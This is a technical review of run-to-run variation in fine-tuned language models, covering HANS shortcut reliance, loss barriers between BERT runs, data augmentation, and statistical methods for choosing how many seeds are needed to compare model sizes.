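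Pretraining's share of the variance also depends on how close the checkpoints are to learning the intended rule. In the geometry experiment, the order of the examples made little difference to the two worst checkpoints, whose runs all scored below 10%. For the three checkpoints in the middle, scores varied by 17 to 21 points between runs. Yang and Park call these "boundary" checkpoints because some of their runs generalize to mixed examples and others don't. A sample with many boundary checkpoints has more variance within checkpoints, so pretraining accounts for a smaller share of the total.

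The BERT-base checkpoint in the 100-run experiment may be similar on the heuristic-inconsistent lexical-overlap examples, where its runs scored between 5% and 55%. On passives, they scored between 0% and 4%, like runs from the worst geometry checkpoints. If so, a checkpoint can be sensitive to the fine-tuning seed on one construction but not another, and a share measured on HANS as a whole may not apply to either.

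The wide spread among fine-tuning runs from that one checkpoint does not rule out a large effect of pretraining, but the effect would have to be very large to account for most of the variance. The standard deviation across those runs was 12 points on the lexical-overlap examples. If pretraining accounted for 16% of the variance there, as it does for BERT-large's overall HANS score, the standard deviation between checkpoints would be about 5 points. It would have to be about 20 points for pretraining to account for 74%, as it does in the geometry task.

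## Why equally accurate runs learn different rules

Some researchers look inside finished runs for features that the shortcut-reliant ones share. This shows only a correlation, because the shared feature may be a by-product. Others change the training and measure what happens, which can establish a cause.

### Loss barriers between runs

A fine-tuned BERT-base model is a list of about 110 million weights, so blending two runs, A and B, only takes a weighted average of each pair of corresponding weights:

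θ(α) = α · θ_A + (1 − α) · θ_B

This is linear interpolation. Setting α to 1 gives run A, setting it to 0 gives run B, and the values in between give models on the straight line connecting them. Nobody trained these in-between models, but their loss is easy to measure. If it rises above the weighted average of the two runs' own losses, there is a loss barrier between the runs. Its height is the largest value along the line of

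loss(θ(α)) − [α · loss(θ_A) + (1 − α) · loss(θ_B)]

If both runs have a loss of 0.45 and the halfway model has a loss of 0.60, the barrier is at least 0.15 high. Two runs with no barrier between them lie in the same basin of the loss landscape.

Studies of image classifiers had usually found no loss barriers between models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues found such barriers between BERT runs. Using the 100 MNLI runs from McCoy and colleagues, they first compared the five best and five worst on the heuristic-inconsistent lexical-overlap examples from HANS. They found little or no barrier within either group, but clear barriers between the two groups. They measured loss on ordinary MNLI examples, so a difference that shows up on HANS can also be detected using data on which the runs seem alike.

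Juneja and colleagues easily found curved paths between good and bad runs along which the MNLI loss stayed nearly constant. The two groups are therefore not in completely separate valleys, although a ridge of higher loss lies on the straight line between them. This makes the conjecture that runs end up in different local minima only loosely right.

### Two clusters of BERT runs

To sort all 100 runs, Juneja and colleagues calculated a distance for every pair, namely the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between them. A clustering algorithm then divided the runs into two groups. These are their average accuracies in percent, with standard deviations in parentheses:

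| Test data | Larger cluster (88 runs) | Smaller cluster (12 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | 84.4 (0.2) | 83.9 (0.2) |
| HANS, lexical overlap, non-entailment | 30.1 (11.0) | 9.6 (3.3) |

Even the best of the 12 runs in the smaller cluster got about 16% of the lexical-overlap examples right. But most of the variation is within the larger cluster. The 20.5-point difference between the cluster means contributes 0.88 × 0.12 × 20.5² ≈ 44 to the variance, and the variation inside the clusters contributes about 108, so cluster membership accounts for about 29% of the total. Removing the 12 low runs would reduce the standard deviation from 12 points to 11.

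A run's exact position relative to the two clusters is more informative than cluster membership alone. Position had a correlation of −0.65 with lexical-overlap accuracy when the barriers were based on 256 MNLI examples, and a stronger one with 512, so it accounts for at least 42% of the variance in that accuracy.

Juneja and colleagues describe runs in the smaller cluster as treating sentences as unordered sets of words, and runs in the larger one as sensitive to syntax. Their evidence is that runs in the larger cluster tend to do worse on HANS's constituent examples, where following the heuristic could involve recognizing a grammatical unit. This interpretation is less certain than the existence of the clusters. A run that always followed the lexical-overlap heuristic would also fail on the constituent examples, so it is odd that the runs with more lexical-overlap errors do better on them.

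The clusters also differ in ordinary accuracy, by half a point on MNLI. That gap is small, but it is 2.5 times the standard deviation within the larger cluster, while the gap on the lexical-overlap examples is 1.9 times. The smaller cluster may therefore be slightly worse in general, not just more reliant on one shortcut.

Evidence from other tasks is weaker. The 100 BERT runs trained to recognize duplicate questions also formed two clusters, but their average scores on question pairs with rearranged words were only 1.2 points apart (43.6 and 42.4). Of 48 runs trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, only one stood apart from the rest. It scored highest on sentences from unfamiliar sources, but one run isn't enough to establish a pattern.

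RoBERTa runs trained on MNLI formed no clear clusters. Diender's RoBERTa-base runs still had standard deviations of up to 10 points on individual HANS templates, so runs can differ a lot without forming separate clusters.

### Differences inside the models

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for the layers where the runs diverge. From the same 100 runs, they took the ten that did best and the ten that did worst on the lexical-overlap examples. They then "stitched" these runs in pairs, joining the early layers of one to the later layers of another with no further training.

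If the switch came in the first three quarters of the network, the stitched models lost almost no accuracy on MNLI. If it came later, combining a good run with a bad one lowered accuracy significantly, while combining two good runs or two bad runs still barely lowered it. A statistical comparison of the layers' outputs also located the difference in the late layers.

The similarity in the early layers may partly reflect the runs' common starting point, since fine-tuning may change those layers too little for the runs to differ there. Brown and colleagues left out the 80 runs in the middle, so their results can't show whether the difference is gradual.

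Internal differences like these can predict behavior without causing it. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of parentheses. Every training string either was properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a model could succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting. The string ")(" distinguishes the two rules because it has equal numbers of each but isn't properly nested.

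Li and colleagues then examined the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine how much each position in a text draws on the others. Models with heads that tracked nesting errors usually applied the nesting rule to strings like ")(". But disabling these heads showed that some had been suppressing the rule. So such a head is a good sign that a model follows the rule, even though the head isn't what implements it.

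There is causal evidence for simpler abilities. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied ten pretraining runs at each of five Pythia sizes. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared suddenly and at different times in different runs, and in some of the smaller models it never appeared. For several such abilities, the researchers took the first saved snapshot that had the ability and copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads into the snapshot before it, which recovered most of the missing performance. Because both snapshots came from the same run, this shows what a run gains when it acquires an ability, but not why another run never acquires it.

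Editing the input can show that a model depends on a shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model rewrite sentence pairs to remove a suspicious pattern without changing the relation between premise and hypothesis. They then checked whether the probability of the label associated with that pattern fell. It did for 9 of 10 patterns with BERT-base and for 6 with RoBERTa-base. These tests explain a model's predictions, but not why two runs of the same model differ.

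### Two groups or a continuum?

Many of the 100 BERT runs must have scored between the lowest (5%) and highest (55%) results on the lexical-overlap examples. The standard deviation is 12 points, but it would be about 25 if every run had scored at one of those two extremes.

Although the runs fall into two clusters, BERT's results look more like a continuum with a distinct group of poor runs at the low end than like two clearly separate peaks. If scores in each cluster followed a bell curve, the combined distribution would have a small bump near 10% and a broad peak near 30%, but the dip between them would be too shallow to detect reliably with 100 runs. Juneja and colleagues also call the link between clusters and behavior continuous, because runs near the boundary of the larger cluster behave a little more like those in the smaller one.

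Small models trained from scratch come closer to learning either one rule or the other. Most of Li and colleagues' parenthesis models either counted the parentheses or checked their nesting. A small third group judged unfamiliar strings only by whether they began with an opening parenthesis, although its models were almost always right on ordinary test strings.

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained transformers on the question-formation task from McCoy, Frank and Linzen's 2018 experiment, using 50 seeds for each of several training sets. To form a question, a network can learn to move either the main verb's auxiliary or the first auxiliary. Every model was perfect on ordinary test questions. On questions that distinguish the two rules, some runs settled at 0% or 100% accuracy, while others kept swinging between the rules during training. The final scores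 had two clear peaks only when the researchers excluded the unstable runs.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 80 seeds of the same kind of model at different depths. With three layers, the scores had a single peak at about 70%. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%. A dip test, which measures departure from the best-fitting single-peaked distribution, confirmed more than one peak. A larger model can thus follow rules more consistently within each run while its runs differ more in which rule they follow.

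They also found two groups of runs in a pretrained language model. They randomized the final layers of Qwen2.5, a 2024 model family, and trained it further with 80 seeds on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. Some runs of the 0.5-billion-weight version scored near 0% because they failed to answer in the required format, while the others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. All runs of the 1.5-billion-weight version scored around 25% or higher. The two groups differed in whether they learned the answer format, so this result doesn't show that pretrained models divide as sharply over shortcuts.

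When results have two peaks, an average can be misleading. If 80% of runs score 100% and the rest score 0%, the average is 80% and the standard deviation is 40 points, but no run scores 80%.

### Adding and removing training examples

If runs differ because the training data fit more than one rule, adding examples that fit only the intended rule should raise the average score on the challenge set and bring the runs' scores closer together. A higher average alone would be weaker evidence, because the new examples might help every run equally and leave the differences between them unchanged.

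Qin and colleagues tested this on artificial language by changing the training data. Their models learned to copy statements as well as form questions. When no statement had a clause in the middle, like "who doesn't sing" in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", all 50 runs failed to learn the correct rule. When every statement had such a clause, most runs learned it. When the data mixed the two kinds of statement, more runs were unstable and results varied more between seeds.

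The variety of sentence structures also mattered. When all the statements had a clause in the middle, models trained on fewer than five structures memorized them. With 5 to 20, training was unstable and runs differed. With 50 or more, runs reliably learned the correct rule. Because Qin and colleagues controlled the data, this is causal evidence that training data affect the spread between runs as well as the average, at least for small models and a 72-word vocabulary.

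Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, did a similar experiment with BERT-base and MNLI. They took hypotheses such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" and used each one as a new premise. The new hypothesis was the same sentence with subject and object swapped ("16 El Grecos contain this small collection"), with the label non-entailment. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 of these pairs to MNLI and did 15 runs with each number. The baseline was the 100 earlier runs. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

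| Test examples | Correct label | None added | 101 added | 405 added | 1,215 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | any of the three | 84 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| Subject-object swap | non-entailment | 19 | 53 | 100 | 100 |
| Other lexical overlap | non-entailment | 30 | 44 | 64 | 66 |
| Lexical overlap | entailment | 96 | 93 | 77 | 77 |
| Subsequence | non-entailment | 5 | 9 | 25 | 23 |
| Constituent | non-entailment | 13 | 17 | 23 | 18 |

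The 405 pairs make up about 0.1% of the training data, but models trained with them solved the subject-object swaps completely. The pairs also helped with constructions not in the added data. With 1,215 pairs, accuracy on the relative-clause template rose from 33% to 83%. Adding sentences with shuffled words and random labels brought no improvement, so the syntactic information in the new pairs must have mattered.

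Min and colleagues conclude that BERT already represents much of the relevant syntax but that training on MNLI does little to make the model use it. Passives are an exception. Accuracy on them rose from 1% to only 29% with 405 added pairs, and to only 13% with 1,215.

Part of the gain came from answering "non-entailment" more often, since accuracy on lexical-overlap examples fell from 96% to 77% when the correct answer was entailment. But accuracy rose from 28% to 73% with the largest set when the correct answer was non-entailment, raising the average of the two from 62% to 75%.

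Min and colleagues plotted the individual runs but gave no standard deviations. For the swaps, the average rounds to 100%, so it was at least 99.5%, and the 15 runs fell short of perfect scores by at most 7.5 points in total. Their standard deviation was therefore at most 1.9 points, compared with 17 without the added pairs.

That large drop fits underspecification, although scores so close to 100% have little room to vary. The lexical-overlap non-entailment group as a whole would be a fairer test, because averages of 28% and 73% both leave room for runs to differ. We can't tell from the published averages whether the spread there fell from its original 12 points.

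*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) did the reverse, removing training examples that contradict the shortcut. The researchers deleted MNLI's non-entailment pairs in order of word overlap, starting with the highest. Accuracy on HANS fell steadily, and after they had deleted 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models did about as well as guessing. Deleting the same number of examples at random had no such effect.

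Both experiments show that the few counterexamples in MNLI affect how much BERT relies on word overlap on average. They are less direct evidence that the shortage of counterexamples causes the differences between runs.

### Can other changes to training narrow the spread?

Longer training raises average accuracy on HANS. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base for up to 20 passes, accuracy on MNLI leveled off after about three passes, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The loss on high-overlap non-entailment training examples took more than 15 passes to approach zero, so the model was still learning from these rare examples long after its MNLI accuracy had stopped improving.

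The runs did not become noticeably more alike with longer training. Over five seeds, Tu and colleagues' BERT-base models averaged 62.5% on HANS with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, compared with 1.5 in the ten-seed survey by Zhou and colleagues. Longer training may not have caused the larger spread, because the two studies also used different training data and code. Tu and colleagues also kept the snapshot with the best ordinary accuracy from each run, which may have added variation by stopping runs at different points.

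Zhou and colleagues tested whether choosing a better stopping point would help. They set aside 80% of each challenge set for choosing a snapshot from each BERT-base run and used the other 20% for testing. The table compares this with choosing snapshots by MNLI accuracy. It gives average accuracy in percent over ten seeds, with standard deviations in parentheses:

| Test set | Snapshot chosen on MNLI | Snapshot chosen on challenge examples |
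|---|---|---|
| HANS | 61.6 (1.57) | 64.3 (1.51) |
| Stress Test, negation | 55.5 (0.65) | 56.5 (0.83) |
| Stress Test, word overlap | 59.9 (0.88) | 66.0 (2.70) |
| Stress Test, numerical | 41.1 (3.49) | 48.2 (2.64) |
| EQUATE, synthetic | 41.3 (3.19) | 47.6 (1.86) |

Most of the variation on HANS seems to be between whole runs. Choosing a good stopping point in each run raised the average by 2.7 points but hardly changed the spread, which should have shrunk if runs differed only because training happened to stop at a high or low point. The spread fell on the two quantity tests but tripled on word overlap.

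Juneja and colleagues made models more alike by first training only BERT's new classifier, with the pretrained weights fixed, and then fine-tuning the whole model. This greatly reduced the barriers between runs and removed the clear clusters, so the classifier's random initialization seems to help send runs to different basins. But HANS scores shifted only slightly, which means the models still relied on the shortcut.

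The other change is weight decay, which keeps a model's weights small. In Li and colleagues' parenthesis experiment, it made models with the same number of layers behave more consistently on unfamiliar strings. But it favored the nesting rule in two-layer models and the counting rule in one-layer and three-layer models, so greater consistency did not always mean a better rule.

Debiasing methods target a known shortcut. In one common design, a simple model sees only features such as word overlap, and the main model learns less from examples that the simple model already gets right. These methods often raise the average on HANS, but there is little sign that they reduce the spread:

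- In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019), Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer noticed large differences between runs on HANS and suspected that their debiasing method might be making them worse.
- *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (2021) also reports high variance between debiased runs, and lists four earlier papers that found the same.
- *Mind the Trade-off* (2020) gives averages over five runs for each debiasing method because scores on such tests can vary so much.
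- In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022), debiased training data raised HANS accuracy by up to 13.3 points, but the high variance on HANS still made five runs per experiment necessary.

*Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) describes further training of BERT on examples that a simple word-based model failed to learn or learned and then forgot. Over five seeds, the average on HANS was 70.5% and the best run scored 71.3%, so the standard deviation was at most 1.6 points. Ordinary BERT-base has a similar standard deviation on HANS as a whole, so this result doesn't show that the further training reduced the spread between runs.

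Letting several runs vote on each answer would reduce the spread, because random differences between runs partly average out, but it could also lower the average accuracy. BERT-base gets 19% of subject-object swaps right on average. If all the swaps are equally difficult, a majority vote of three runs would get only about 9% right, because at least two of the three would have to be right on the same example.

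## How many runs a comparison of model sizes needs

No change to training has reliably made runs more alike, so a researcher comparing two model sizes has to average over several runs of each. The number of runs needed depends mainly on how much they vary and on the smallest difference that matters. It also depends on whether the claim is about two particular checkpoints or about model size in general.

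### The risk of relying on one run

Suppose that a large model is truly better than a small one by 10 points, on average, on the heuristic-inconsistent lexical-overlap examples in HANS. Suppose also that runs of each size have a standard deviation of 12 points, as the BERT-base runs of McCoy and colleagues did. The difference between one run of each size then has a standard deviation of √(12² + 12²), or about 17 points, which is more than the true difference. If scores follow a bell curve, the smaller model will often come out ahead:

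| Runs of each size | Standard deviation of the difference between averages | Chance that the smaller model scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.0 | 28% |
| 2 | 12.0 | 20% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 9% |
| 10 | 5.4 | 3% |
| 20 | 3.8 | 0.4% |

Ranking two model sizes correctly is a weak standard, because a coin toss would do so half the time. A stricter standard is to require a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. In their speech recognition study, Ginjala and colleagues require two single runs to differ by at least 2.77 times the run-to-run standard deviation (1.96 × √2, where 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its center). With a standard deviation of 12 points, the runs must differ by at least 33 points. If the true difference were 10 points, two runs would differ by that much only about 9% of the time, and the measured difference would then be at least three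 times the true one.

A comparison can mislead even with five runs of each model size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs of one algorithm with identical settings, split into two groups of five. A statistical test found a significant difference between the groups, with a p-value of 0.0016. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there is no true difference.) In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared an algorithm with itself on a simulated running robot, using two sets of five runs, and got a p-value of 0.031.

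### A formula for the number of runs

The usual way to plan a comparison is to fix two probabilities. The significance level, normally 5%, is the chance of finding a difference when there is none. Power, normally set at 80%, is the chance of detecting a true difference of a given size.

With n runs of each size and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

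√[(s₁² + s₂²) / n]

The observed difference counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true difference d has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its center. So d must equal 2.80 standard errors, and solving for n gives

runs per size = 7.85 × (s₁² + s₂²) / d²

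These are the results for the two spreads measured in the 100-run experiment, assuming both sizes vary equally:

| True difference | Spread of 12 points (all lexical-overlap non-entailment examples) | Spread of 17 points (subject-object swaps only) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 6 runs per size | 12 |
| 10 points | 23 | 46 |
| 5 points | 91 | 182 |

Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs, and so does doubling the spread.

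The spread in this formula must be the spread between independent training runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, uses the same formula and warns against substituting other kinds of noise. This mistake is easy to make with HANS. A run that gets 28% of 5,000 examples right has a sampling error of only about 0.6 points, and using 0.6 in the formula instead of 12 would suggest that a single run is more than enough.

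Recent models need repeated runs too. With the run-to-run spread of about 5 points in *What Broke & Why*, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per version, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes about 99. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. The standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was about 4.4 points, more than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe. By the formula, detecting a 5-point gain with that spread would take 13 runs per version, and a 2-point gain would take 76.

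The number of runs needed also depends on what the researcher measures. In that study, the model reasoned in Greek every time in all three of the runs compared, so one run would have been enough to show that it had learned to do so. Bui, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights using ten seeds per task. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.09 points on a large question-matching task and 5.17 on COPA, a small test of cause and effect, so the number of runs needed for one test can't be applied to another.

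### Base and large models in the 2020 survey

The ten-seed averages and standard deviations that Zhou and colleagues published in 2020 show what the formula implies for real models:

| Test set | Family | Large minus base (points) | Runs per size for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, overall | BERT | +10.1 | 1 |
| HANS, overall | RoBERTa | +3.5 | 2 |
| HANS, overall | XLNet | +9.5 | 1 |
| Stress Test, negation | BERT | +6.9 | 1 |
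| Stress Test, negation | RoBERTa | +2.6 | 6 |
| Stress Test, negation | XLNet | +3.3 | 8 |
| Stress Test, word overlap | BERT | +4.9 | 2 |
| Stress Test, word overlap | RoBERTa | −0.3 | 389 |
| Stress Test, word overlap | XLNet | +3.8 | 6 |

Where the formula gives 1, the difference is so large compared with the spread that almost any pair of runs would show it. A researcher still needs several runs to know that the spread is small. The low run counts for HANS apply only to its overall score, in which the most variable group has a weight of one sixth.

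The table uses observed differences, which are only estimates of the true ones. With ten runs of each size, the 95% confidence interval for RoBERTa's improvement on negation is about 1.2 to 4.1 points. If the true improvement were 1.2 points, detecting it would take about 27 runs per size instead of 6. It is therefore better to choose d before the experiment, as the smallest difference that would matter, than to take it from earlier results.

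For RoBERTa on word overlap, 389 runs per size would be a waste, since a difference of 0.3 points hardly matters. The ten existing runs already give a 95% interval of −1.6 to +1.1 points for the large model's advantage, so the large checkpoint is at most slightly better or worse than the base one on this test. A non-significant result alone would not show this, because a very noisy comparison can be non-significant even when the true difference is large.

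The large RoBERTa model needs more runs than the base model because it varies about three times as much on negation. Extra runs of the large model therefore reduce the error more. Three base runs and six large ones would give the same power as six of each, although the large runs take more compute.

### When the spread is only an estimate

The formula treats the standard deviations as known. In practice they come from the same few runs, which adds uncertainty in two ways.

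The threshold of 1.96 standard errors is too low for small samples. Under the t-distribution, which is wider than the normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for an average of three runs extends 4.30 standard errors to each side. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) uses the t-distribution for three pretraining runs of each of four model designs. The proposed design still had a significantly lower loss than the other three, because the differences were much larger than the spread between runs.

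When comparing two sizes, the appropriate version is Welch's t-test, which doesn't assume that both vary equally. It divides the difference between the averages by

√(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

and compares the result with a t-distribution. For the ten runs of each size in the 2020 survey, this gives a p-value of about 0.003 for RoBERTa on negation and 0.01 for XLNet. At the planning stage, the correction adds about one run per size if the two spreads are equal and up to two if they are very unequal, so 6 becomes 7 or 8.

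The second, more serious problem is that a standard deviation estimated from five runs can be far from the true one, and the number of runs needed depends on its square. This table shows the 95% range for the true spread after pilot experiments with different numbers of runs. The last column assumes an estimated spread of 12 points for both model sizes, for which the formula gives 23 runs for a 10-point difference.

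| Runs in the pilot | True spread, as a multiple of the estimate | Runs per size that could really be needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 | 9 to 187 |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 | 11 to 76 |
| 20 | 0.8 to 1.5 | 14 to 49 |

Advice on pilot size differs. Bui and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that 5 to 10 seeds are enough to estimate the variance. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a pilot of about 10, and Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20. Five seeds may be enough to show that a test is unstable, but the table suggests that five are too few for planning.

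Underestimating the spread in the pilot is worse than overestimating it, because the experiment is then likely to miss a real difference, whereas an overestimate only leads to some unnecessary runs. Small pilots are also slightly more likely to underestimate the spread than overestimate it. Colas and colleagues give an example in which a researcher plans 7 runs when 17 are needed, based on a plausible underestimate from five pilot runs. They advise doing more runs than the formula gives.

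Ginjala and colleagues are similarly cautious about their own numbers. For one measure of how unequally their system treats different accents, the formula gave 94 as the number of seeds needed. They read this as "more than anyone will train" because they estimated the spread from six runs and consider the figure accurate only to an order of magnitude.

### Adding the pretraining seed

All the calculations so far concern fine-tuning runs from one pretrained checkpoint of each size. A claim that larger models rely less on shortcuts is about what pretraining at each size tends to produce, so random variation between pretraining runs matters too.

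As before, B is the variance between checkpoints and W the variance within them. If a researcher has m checkpoints of one size and fine-tunes each of them k times, the variance of the overall average is

B/m + W/(m × k)

Adding fine-tuning runs shrinks only the second term. The next table assumes, for illustration, that the standard deviation is 6 points both between and within checkpoints.

| Checkpoints | Runs from each | Total runs | Standard error of the average (points) |
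|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 2.0 |
| 25 | 4 | 100 | 1.3 |

Ten runs from ten different checkpoints are far more useful for comparing model sizes than 100 runs from one checkpoint. They are also about as useful as 100 runs spread across five checkpoints, the design D'Amour and colleagues used for BERT-large.

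The earlier formula still works if m replaces the number of runs and B + W/k replaces each variance. With the same illustrative spreads, detecting a 10-point difference between sizes takes 12 checkpoints of each size with one run each, or 7 with five runs each. With fewer than 6 checkpoints per size, no number of runs per checkpoint would be enough.

Pretraining takes so much more compute than fine-tuning that it can be worth fine-tuning each new checkpoint many times. If pretraining one checkpoint takes c times as much compute as one fine-tuning run, the most efficient number of runs per checkpoint is √(c × W/B), where W is the variance between runs from the same checkpoint and B is the variance between checkpoints. A MultiBERTs checkpoint took about 1,728 TPU-hours to pretrain, and fine-tuning BERT takes at most about one, so the most efficient number is about 42 if W and B are equal. But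 the first few runs give most of the benefit, and going from five runs per checkpoint to an unlimited number would reduce the variance by only a sixth.

Released checkpoints need no further pretraining, so a researcher should fine-tune every available checkpoint once before fine-tuning any of them again. The collection from van der Wal and colleagues is suitable because it has ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes. With the illustrative spreads, fine-tuning each checkpoint once would be enough to detect a difference of about 11 points between two sizes. Fine-tuning each one many times would lower the smallest detectable difference to about 7.5 points.

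### Two released models or two sizes

A researcher with one checkpoint of each size can still make a valid claim about those two checkpoints. For someone choosing which of two downloadable models to fine-tune, only W matters, because differences between other possible checkpoints don't affect the choice. Sellam and colleagues call such a checkpoint an artifact, to distinguish it from the procedure that produced it.

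The base and large models in the 2020 survey are artifacts in this sense. RoBERTa-large's 2.6-point advantage over RoBERTa-base on negation is significant for the two released checkpoints. Whether it reflects a general effect of size depends on how much other RoBERTa checkpoints would differ, which nobody can estimate from one checkpoint of each size. In the experiment by D'Amour and colleagues, pretraining accounted for about 48% of BERT-large's variance on negation. If the same share applied to both RoBERTa models, the standard error for a claim about size would be about 2.2 points instead of 0.7, and a 2.6-point advantage would no longer be significant.

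A claim about size that passes this test still applies only to the pretraining method used. A larger model may also have been trained on different text or for longer, and repeated fine-tuning runs cannot separate those effects from the effect of size.

### The Multi-Bootstrap

Sellam and colleagues designed a method, the Multi-Bootstrap, that accounts for chance in both the checkpoints and the test examples. It is a form of bootstrapping, which estimates how much a result would vary in new experiments by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data already collected. For a comparison of two sizes it works as follows:

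1. For each size, make a table with one row per test example and one column per checkpoint. Each cell records whether the model was right. If there are several fine-tuning runs from a checkpoint, average over all of them.
2. Draw a random sample of rows with replacement, as many as there are in the table. Some examples will appear twice or more and others not at all. Use the same rows for both sizes.
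3. Draw a random sample of columns with replacement, separately for each size.
4. Calculate each size's average accuracy in its resampled table, and subtract one from the other.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 1,000 times.

The middle 95% of the resulting differences forms a confidence interval. The share of differences below zero serves as the p-value for the claim that the larger model is better.

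Step 3 is different when both versions of a model come from the same checkpoint, for example before and after some treatment. The researcher can then make a paired comparison by drawing the same columns for both versions, which cancels out much of the random variation between checkpoints. Sellam and colleagues used a paired comparison to test whether 50,000 more steps of pretraining on text with swapped gender pronouns reduced gender bias in BERT. The bias scores of treated and untreated models overlapped, but bias fell for most checkpoints, and the average reduction of 0.162 had a p-value of 0.001.

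Comparisons of model size are unpaired, because BERT-base and BERT-large can't start from the same checkpoint. Giving both the same pretraining seed doesn't usefully pair them, since their weights differ in number and shape. Sellam and colleagues assume that the errors for the two models are uncorrelated. That assumption makes the result slightly too cautious if luck affects both models in the same direction.

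Sharing a seed can be more meaningful in other experiments. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares two designs of game-playing agent using the same 30 seeds for both, and each seed also fixes the order of the training maps. Two sizes of BERT could also share an order of fine-tuning examples, but it's not known whether an order that works well for one size works well for the other.

### What happens when one source of chance is left out

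A second experiment by Sellam and colleagues shows why it matters to resample both seeds and examples. They pretrained 25 checkpoints from scratch on the text with swapped pronouns and compared them with the 25 that had only received the extra 50,000 steps. On a test that measures bias over 60 occupations, the average score was 0.192 for the checkpoints trained from scratch and 0.256 for the others.

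| What the bootstrap resampled | Question it answers | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints only | Would new checkpoints differ on these 60 occupations? | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | Would these checkpoints differ on new occupations? | 0.053 |
| Both | Would new checkpoints differ on new occupations? | 0.132 |

The evidence that pretraining from scratch helps is weak when both sources of chance are included, but resampling only the checkpoints would have made it look strong.

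Using the method on HANS means choosing which unit to resample. Its 5,000 heuristic-inconsistent lexical-overlap examples come from five templates, so resampling them one by one would treat them as independent when they are not. The bias experiment had 720 sentences built from 60 occupations, and Sellam and colleagues avoided the same problem by resampling the occupations. The equivalent unit in HANS is the template, but five templates are too few to resample.

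Alternatively, the comparison can keep the templates fixed and limit its claim to those constructions. *Memory or a Clock?* makes this distinction for its game maps, some of which are harder than others for all agents. That variation adds uncertainty to a claim about new maps, but it cancels out when agents are compared on a fixed set that they all play.

Resampling also needs enough checkpoints, because with only five it understates the variance of their average by about a fifth. When Colas and colleagues applied an ordinary bootstrap to groups of fewer than ten runs of the same algorithm, it gave false positives about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. They recommend the bootstrap only for 20 or more runs, and Welch's test for fewer. The 25 MultiBERTs checkpoints meet this standard, but ten checkpoints per size do not. With ten, it is safer to average the runs from each checkpoint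 and apply Welch's test to the averages.

### When runs fall into two groups

Some small models trained from scratch learn either one rule or another, with few runs in between. The useful quantity is then the share of runs that adopt the better rule. The same formula applies, because a yes-or-no outcome with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p). To distinguish a size at which 30% of runs adopt the better rule from one at which 60% do, a researcher needs

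7.85 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.3² ≈ 40 runs per size

Distinguishing 50% from 60% would take 385 runs per size. With five runs per size, a comparison between 30% and 60% would put the two sizes in the wrong order 9% of the time and show a tie another 15% of the time.

Even when every run in a small set fails, the true success rate may be well above zero. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with random rewards, notes that eight runs without a success are compatible with a true success rate of almost 37%. For five runs the figure is 52%, and for 40 it is 9%. Testing each run on more questions doesn't narrow this range, because each run still counts as one observation, so the study's 200 evaluation questions do not substitute for 200 training seeds.

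Before seeing the results, a researcher also has to decide what counts as adopting the rule, since moving the threshold changes the share of runs that qualify. BERT's scores on HANS have no clear gap where a threshold would naturally fall, so averages are more suitable there.

### Testing thirty templates at once

If two model sizes don't differ at all and are compared on each of the 30 HANS templates with independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. The average number of false positives is 1.5. In that case, a paper that reported only the most striking template would usually be reporting a false positive.

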